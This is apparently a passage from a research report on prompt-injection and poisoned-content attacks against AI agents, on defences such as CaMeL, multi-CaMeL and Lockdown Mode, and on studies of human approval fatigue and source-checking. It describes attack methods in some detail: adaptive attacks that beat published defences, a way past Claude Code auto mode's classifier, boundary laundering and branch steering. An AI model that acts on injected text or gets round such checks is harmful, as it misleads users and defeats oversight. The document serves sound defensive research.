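Measured success rates also depend on the test. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called TRAP, in which attacks on six leading models succeeded 13 to 43% of the time, far above the competition's rates.

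### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Many defences score well because their designers tested them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Their automated methods generate candidate texts, score how close each comes to working, alter the best ones, and repeat. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust.

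Two of the defences rely on wording. *Spotlighting* marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but attacks found by the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful text presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the attacker's goal appears to be part of carrying out that request.

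Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often a hostile web page succeeds. It does show that the earlier 1% figure reflected weak attacks more than strong defences.

A filter that uses a second model to judge text or actions has the same problem, because an attacker can test against it too. Chang and colleagues had already evaded a perplexity filter this way. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode running Opus 5 that he says works 80% of the time. The agent downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs ordinary-looking code that loads a malicious file from it. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier blocked Claude's command.

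Willison accepts a reader's objection that this isn't strictly prompt injection, since the model never follows an instruction from the website. So the attack doesn't contradict the 720 failures, which concerned injections. But it means that a defence against injected instructions covers only some of the ways outside material can make an agent do harm.

### Keeping the planner away from the page

Another approach assumes that any model that reads a hostile page may fall for it, and limits what this model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It builds on an older idea of Willison's, to use one model for planning and another for reading. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the purchase of air filters like this:

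1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no web pages. It writes a short program: open the article, find out who sells the filters, order two from that seller.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the article. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A second model reads the article and returns the seller's name. It has no tools.
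4. The interpreter labels the name with its source and with who may read it. These labels stay attached when the program combines or copies values.
5. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels and allow or refuse the call.

If the article contains an instruction to email the company's order history to a stranger, the reading model may follow it. But the model can only return the wrong text as the seller's name, because the program has no step for sending email.

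The labels cover attacks that change the values in a program's steps without changing the steps themselves. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an altered recipient address. If the user asked the agent to send an email and the page supplied a false address, the label would show that the address came from an untrusted source, and a rule could stop private data from going there.

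Both parts of CaMeL are necessary. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it without the rules, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

Two other injections succeeded without the rules because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file specified, so the untrusted text again determined the agent's actions.

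#### The price in usefulness

A program written in advance can handle only the situations that the planning model wrote steps for. If the article mentions that the filter has a new part number, an ordinary agent can run another search, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains that step.

| Defence | Tested by | Successful attacks | Loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
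| CaMeL | *ATrust* (2026) | 0.00% | 33.8 points |
| DRIFT, a related design | *ATrust* | 0.54% | 20.7 points |
| CaMeL in each of several agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.0% | 24.8 points |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | *The Same Zero* (2026) | 0.0% | 61.6 points |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. *ATrust* also proposes a competitor to CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on their version of AgentDojo, but the losses shown here come from a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which conflicts with the losses in the table. Part of the difference may come from how CaMeL was set up for each test. CaMeL needs an exact description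 of what each tool returns, because its planning model writes code for results it never sees. It performs worse than it could in tests that omit these descriptions.

The loss seems to shrink as models improve. With CaMeL in each agent, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points, compared with an average of 21.6 across all five models.

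The tool filter, which lets the agent use only tools that seem necessary for the task, had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent completed only 25.0% of the banking tasks, down from 86.6% without a defence. A rate of zero can be worthless, since an agent that did nothing would also resist every attack. The same paper's own defence, which checks where an action is directed, allowed 0.5% of attacks and reduced task completion by only 6.9 percentage points. But the banking test alone would not have revealed that its checks looked for a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool calls the field "recipients".

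Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out alternatives for whatever might appear. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With the best commercial models, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent.

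#### Several protected agents together

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and the protection can fail when one agent hands off to another. Peters-Gill et al. connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider as well.

The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their original programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step to send the email. The researchers call this *boundary laundering* because the hand-off makes untrusted text look trusted. The summariser in the air-filter example would create the same vulnerability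 if the purchasing system's planning model read the form as part of its instructions.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving planner gets a trusted instruction, such as "send this text to this person". The text itself travels separately, with its labels, and never reaches the planner. The interpreter blocks the hand-off if any part of the instruction depends on tool output.

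When each agent had its own CaMeL, about nine of 4,745 attempted attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering, while none succeeded against Multi-CaMeL. The difference is small, and the attacks came from a benchmark designed for single agents, so attacks aimed at the hand-off might have widened it. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a value, and the existing interpreter misses some indirect influences.

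### Limiting what the agent can combine

A simpler rule is not to give an agent all three parts of what Willison calls the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The agent that Rall and colleagues attacked had all three, and a single web tool supplied two of them.

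Research agents need to read untrusted text, and many company agents need private data to be useful. Willison considers outward communication the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting the requests that ChatGPT can send to outside servers. The limits are fixed rules, so an attacker can't turn them off by manipulating the model. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

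According to OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode, an injection in a web page or file can still affect the accuracy of a response. Lockdown Mode would keep the order history inside the company, but ChatGPT could still recommend Brightleaf.

### A false claim inside a permitted decision

CaMeL's five steps also all work as intended when the article contains the false sentence about Brightleaf. The user asks for filters from whoever sells them, so the article supplies only the planted claim, not the idea of making a purchase. The planning model writes a sensible program, the reading model correctly extracts the claim, and the program orders from Brightleaf.

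Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a closely related attack, which they call *branch steering*. Plans for browsing the web usually include a step for closing cookie notices. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and landed on an attacker's website. The agent followed its plan exactly but mistook the advertisement for a real cookie notice.

They also tested two cross-checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's code and the other asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. Attacks designed for each check could get past it. Neither check would help with the air filters, because a second model that reads the same article will also find Brightleaf in it.

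*The LLMbda Calculus* discusses two similar cases left over from CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a false document. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from what they promise. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. That was a scoring mistake, since the agent had not followed any instructions from the attacker, but a traveller who reads a planted review in the agent's answer may still book the hotel. Other systems of this type fail on the same cases, and *The LLMbda Calculus* treats these failures as a limit of the whole approach rather than a flaw in one design.

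The labels can still help because they record that Brightleaf's name came from a public web page. A rule could refuse payments to any recipient the agent learned about this way. This would stop the fraud, but it would also block every honest purchase from a seller the agent found by searching. A company could instead allow payments only to suppliers it has already approved, or have the agent ask an employee before paying anyone new.

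A list of approved suppliers would keep Brightleaf from being paid, but the agent could still be misled into choosing the wrong supplier. Suppose two filter sellers are on the list, and one adds a sentence to the article claiming that the other's filters leak dust. The agent relies on the article and buys from the dishonest seller. The recipient is on the list, the amount is within the budget and no private data has left the company, so checks on these would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, someone would have to find out whether the other seller's filters leak.

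## Studies of people checking what the model produces

An employee has to look beyond what the agent wrote to find out whether the other seller's filters leak dust. People who review an agent's output usually only read the answer, open the pages it cites, or approve an action before the agent carries it out.

### What a reviewer can see

Someone who reads only the answer can compare it with the question and what they already know. They can catch some injected instructions this way, such as one that makes a chatbot suddenly talk like a pirate, but a false claim that fits the question doesn't stand out. A visitor to Austin has no reason to doubt that Sol Azteca exists, especially when the answer cites a Reddit thread beside the name.

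A visitor who opens the thread can check whether it contains the claim, and so catch anything the model invented or misread. The visitor can also see that "highly recommended" rests on a single comment, but opening the thread doesn't show that the comment is false.

A person who approves an action sees the command, payment or message that the agent proposes. An email sending the order history to an unknown address stands out in a task about air filters, but a payment to Brightleaf for two filters doesn't, because the employee asked for filters. Approval comes before the agent acts, which matters because a company that spots a wrong payment afterwards has to get its money back, while a reader who spots an error in a report can ignore it.

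### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses March 2025 browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions. The summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often.

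The 1% figure probably understates how often people check. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited and recorded at most three links per summary. It also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some links may have changed. People who clicked an ordinary result may have been checking the summary too. But even if the true rate were five times as high, people would have opened a cited page in only 5% of visits. Readers of a long research report may be more careful than people glancing at a search summary, which had a median length of 67 words.

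In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people had more reason to pay attention. In March 2024, 303 participants each typed in ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, each at most three sentences long. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Even moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once, which means many people who know how to check still skip most answers.

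### Trust in citations that don't support the answer

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the relevant citations with links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without any, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

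The benefit of random links disappeared when people checked them. Answers whose random citations a participant had checked averaged a rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Checked answers also had lower ratings in general. People may check mainly when they already doubt an answer, as Ding and colleagues suggest, so the lower ratings don't show that checking makes people sceptical.

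A poisoned page would probably survive this kind of check. Readers can tell from the address alone that a link about astronomy doesn't belong beside an answer about taxes, but a poisoned page is on the right subject, or the search would not have returned it. The experiment shows that a citation can raise trust without supporting the answer, but it doesn't measure how people react to a relevant page that contains a false sentence. Someone who opens such a page and finds the claim there is likely to leave more confident.

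### Approval requests and approval fatigue

Most of the public figures on approvals come from Anthropic's Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity also considers approval fatigue a core weakness.

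Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate alone, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

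People also give agents more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the share rises to over 40% among experienced users, who also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have evidently stopped approving each step and now watch for problems instead.

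To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted its own. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

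The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even at the start.

These testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm. A developer whose real database was at risk might read more closely. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Auto mode also did better in the company's data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users choose their own mode, and people who approve manually may be doing different work.

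### Supervising agents that have read hostile text

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent they are working with. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering a question from web sources. In five tasks, the agent read text containing an injected instruction. In the other four, the attack targeted the agent's memory, its document collection or one of its tools. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security, and afterwards asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual.

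| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts the task at suspicious output | 25.0% |

These rates include people who answered "unsure". With the single notice, only 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. Three-quarters of the participants who received the alert still reported nothing unusual, even though it appeared at the suspicious output itself.

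The paper's text gives about 100 people per warning, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits only the tables, which leaves some doubt about the random assignment that the text describes. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance, but both clearly worked better than the notice. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would report something unusual about a sound answer.

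Alerts helped most where checking was easy. In the web search task, 9.8% of participants noticed something with the notice and 50% did with the alert. In the travel task, where the agent had inflated one company's price, the figures were 7.9% and 15%. The attack in the search task disabled the agent's search tool, which a user can see without knowing the right answer. To catch a false price, a user has to look up the real one, so the travel task is more like checking a planted claim.

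Neither confidence nor expertise visibly helped participants notice attacks. Those who were confident that they could spot problems with AI noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.0% and 8.9%). With the single notice, technical professionals noticed attacks less often than other users (6.8% and 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

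People can also put effort into checks that would never have found the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success in finding defects varied widely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for overseeing agents that operate a computer also made people more confident and helped them find errors faster, without making their judgments meaningfully more accurate.

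### What makes a check independent

A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that only Brightleaf still sells the filters, and opens the Wikipedia article to make sure. The claim would be there whether it was true or a stranger had made it up, so finding it leaves the probability at 50%.

The manufacturer's list of dealers is a better check. Assume that it would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If it confirms the claim, the probability becomes:

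Pr[true | confirmed] = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 10%. This page may take the employee no longer to read than the article, but the manufacturer knows who sells its filters without consulting Wikipedia.

A second source is a useful check only if it doesn't derive from the first. A shopping blog that copied the sentence from Wikipedia would match it whether or not it was true, and so would a circular citation like Stoner's. Dates can help, because a page published before the sentence appeared on Wikipedia can't have copied it from there.

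Wikipedia's edit history shows that date, which account added the sentence, what else the account has edited, and whether other editors have removed the sentence before. An account whose only contribution is to name one shop as the sole supplier is suspicious, although honest newcomers also have short histories. Reddit shows when a comment appeared and usually what else the account has posted, but it doesn't publicly show earlier versions of the comment.

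The age of a claim is weaker evidence. If a sentence has stood for years on a busy page, many readers could have corrected it, but an obscure page may have had almost no readers. A sentence added last week has had little chance of being corrected anywhere, though genuine news is just as recent.

Checking a claim this way takes minutes, and a research report can contain dozens of claims, so reviewers will have to choose which ones are worth checking.

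### A thousand poisoned outputs

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs that repeat a planted claim, and each will do harm unless a reviewer stops it. If reviewers inspect a share *s* of the outputs and detect a share *d* of the false claims they inspect, the number that get through is:

1,000 × (1 − s × d)

Suppose reviewers inspect 10% of 1,000 outputs, roughly the rate at which Ding's participants looked at citations, and catch a generous 50% of those they inspect. They would stop 50 outputs and miss the other 950. The table compares this with other assumptions.

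| Review | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% inspected, 50% detected | 50 | 950 |
| All inspected, 13.6% detected | 136 | 864 |
| All inspected, 50% detected | 500 | 500 |
| Two reviewers inspect all, 50% each, independent errors | 750 | 250 |
| Two reviewers inspect all, 50% each, same errors | 500 | 500 |

The detection rate in the third row comes from Anthropic's testers, who were looking at dangerous commands. A plausible false claim with a citation is probably harder to catch.

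The last two rows differ only in whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed. Suppose instead that 500 outputs contain a claim anybody would find odd, and the other 500 contain a plausible one that the cited page supports. Both reviewers catch the first 500 and miss the rest. Each still has a detection rate of 50%, but the second reviewer adds nothing. Ten reviewers with independent errors would together miss about one output, while ten who all rely on the cited page would miss 500.

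In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers' errors were correlated with those of auto mode's classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have blocked 13.6% of these, or about 16. They blocked six, so adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder than average for people to catch too.

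When all the outputs repeat one page, a single discovery can also prevent more harm than the table accounts for. Under the assumptions in the table's second row, a reviewer catches one output in 20 on average. If the first reviewer to catch one removes the sentence from Wikipedia, and agents soon read the corrected article, most of the remaining outputs never occur. This depends on the reviewer reporting the problem at its source, and it fails if the claim is plausible enough to convince every reviewer.

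### Fewer requests, placed before the damage

Supporters of human review can reply that these studies mostly tested it under bad conditions. People read the fiftieth routine request of the day less carefully than a single question about a large payment. On this view, review works when requests are rare, specific, and made before an action that can't be undone.

Some of the evidence supports this. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They clearly read plans more critically, although many rejections probably concern how to do the work rather than safety. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% also suggests that fewer requests would help. Li and colleagues' results support using specific alerts, at least where the user has an easy way to check.

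*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on the live web. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to stop such an action once it was visible to the same degree. Involving people early may therefore work partly by giving the agent fewer opportunities to go wrong, without making people better at spotting an attack.

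*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a more favourable result for supervision. Participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's browser agent Operator, on web pages designed to manipulate visitors' choices. Supervision helped them avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and made the work more demanding. They could see this manipulation happening on the screen, whereas a planted claim has already affected the model's output before the person sees anything.

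Design advice for agents has moved in the same direction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends recording low-risk steps for later checking and asking for confirmation before high-impact ones. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that auditing after the fact can only reconstruct what an agent did, and a small mistake may have spread through several systems by then. Even Anthropic, which argues for replacing most permission requests with a classifier, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

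None of these studies measured how well people catch a planted claim when an agent asks them only once, just before an irreversible step. Asking rarely probably isn't enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions. The request also has to contain something the reviewer can check. If the purchasing agent asks only whether to pay Brightleaf for two filters, the employee will probably say yes. The agent could instead report that the company has never paid this shop, that the name comes from a sentence added to Wikipedia three days ago, and that the manufacturer's list of dealers doesn't include it. That would give the employee a reason to call the manufacturer before paying.
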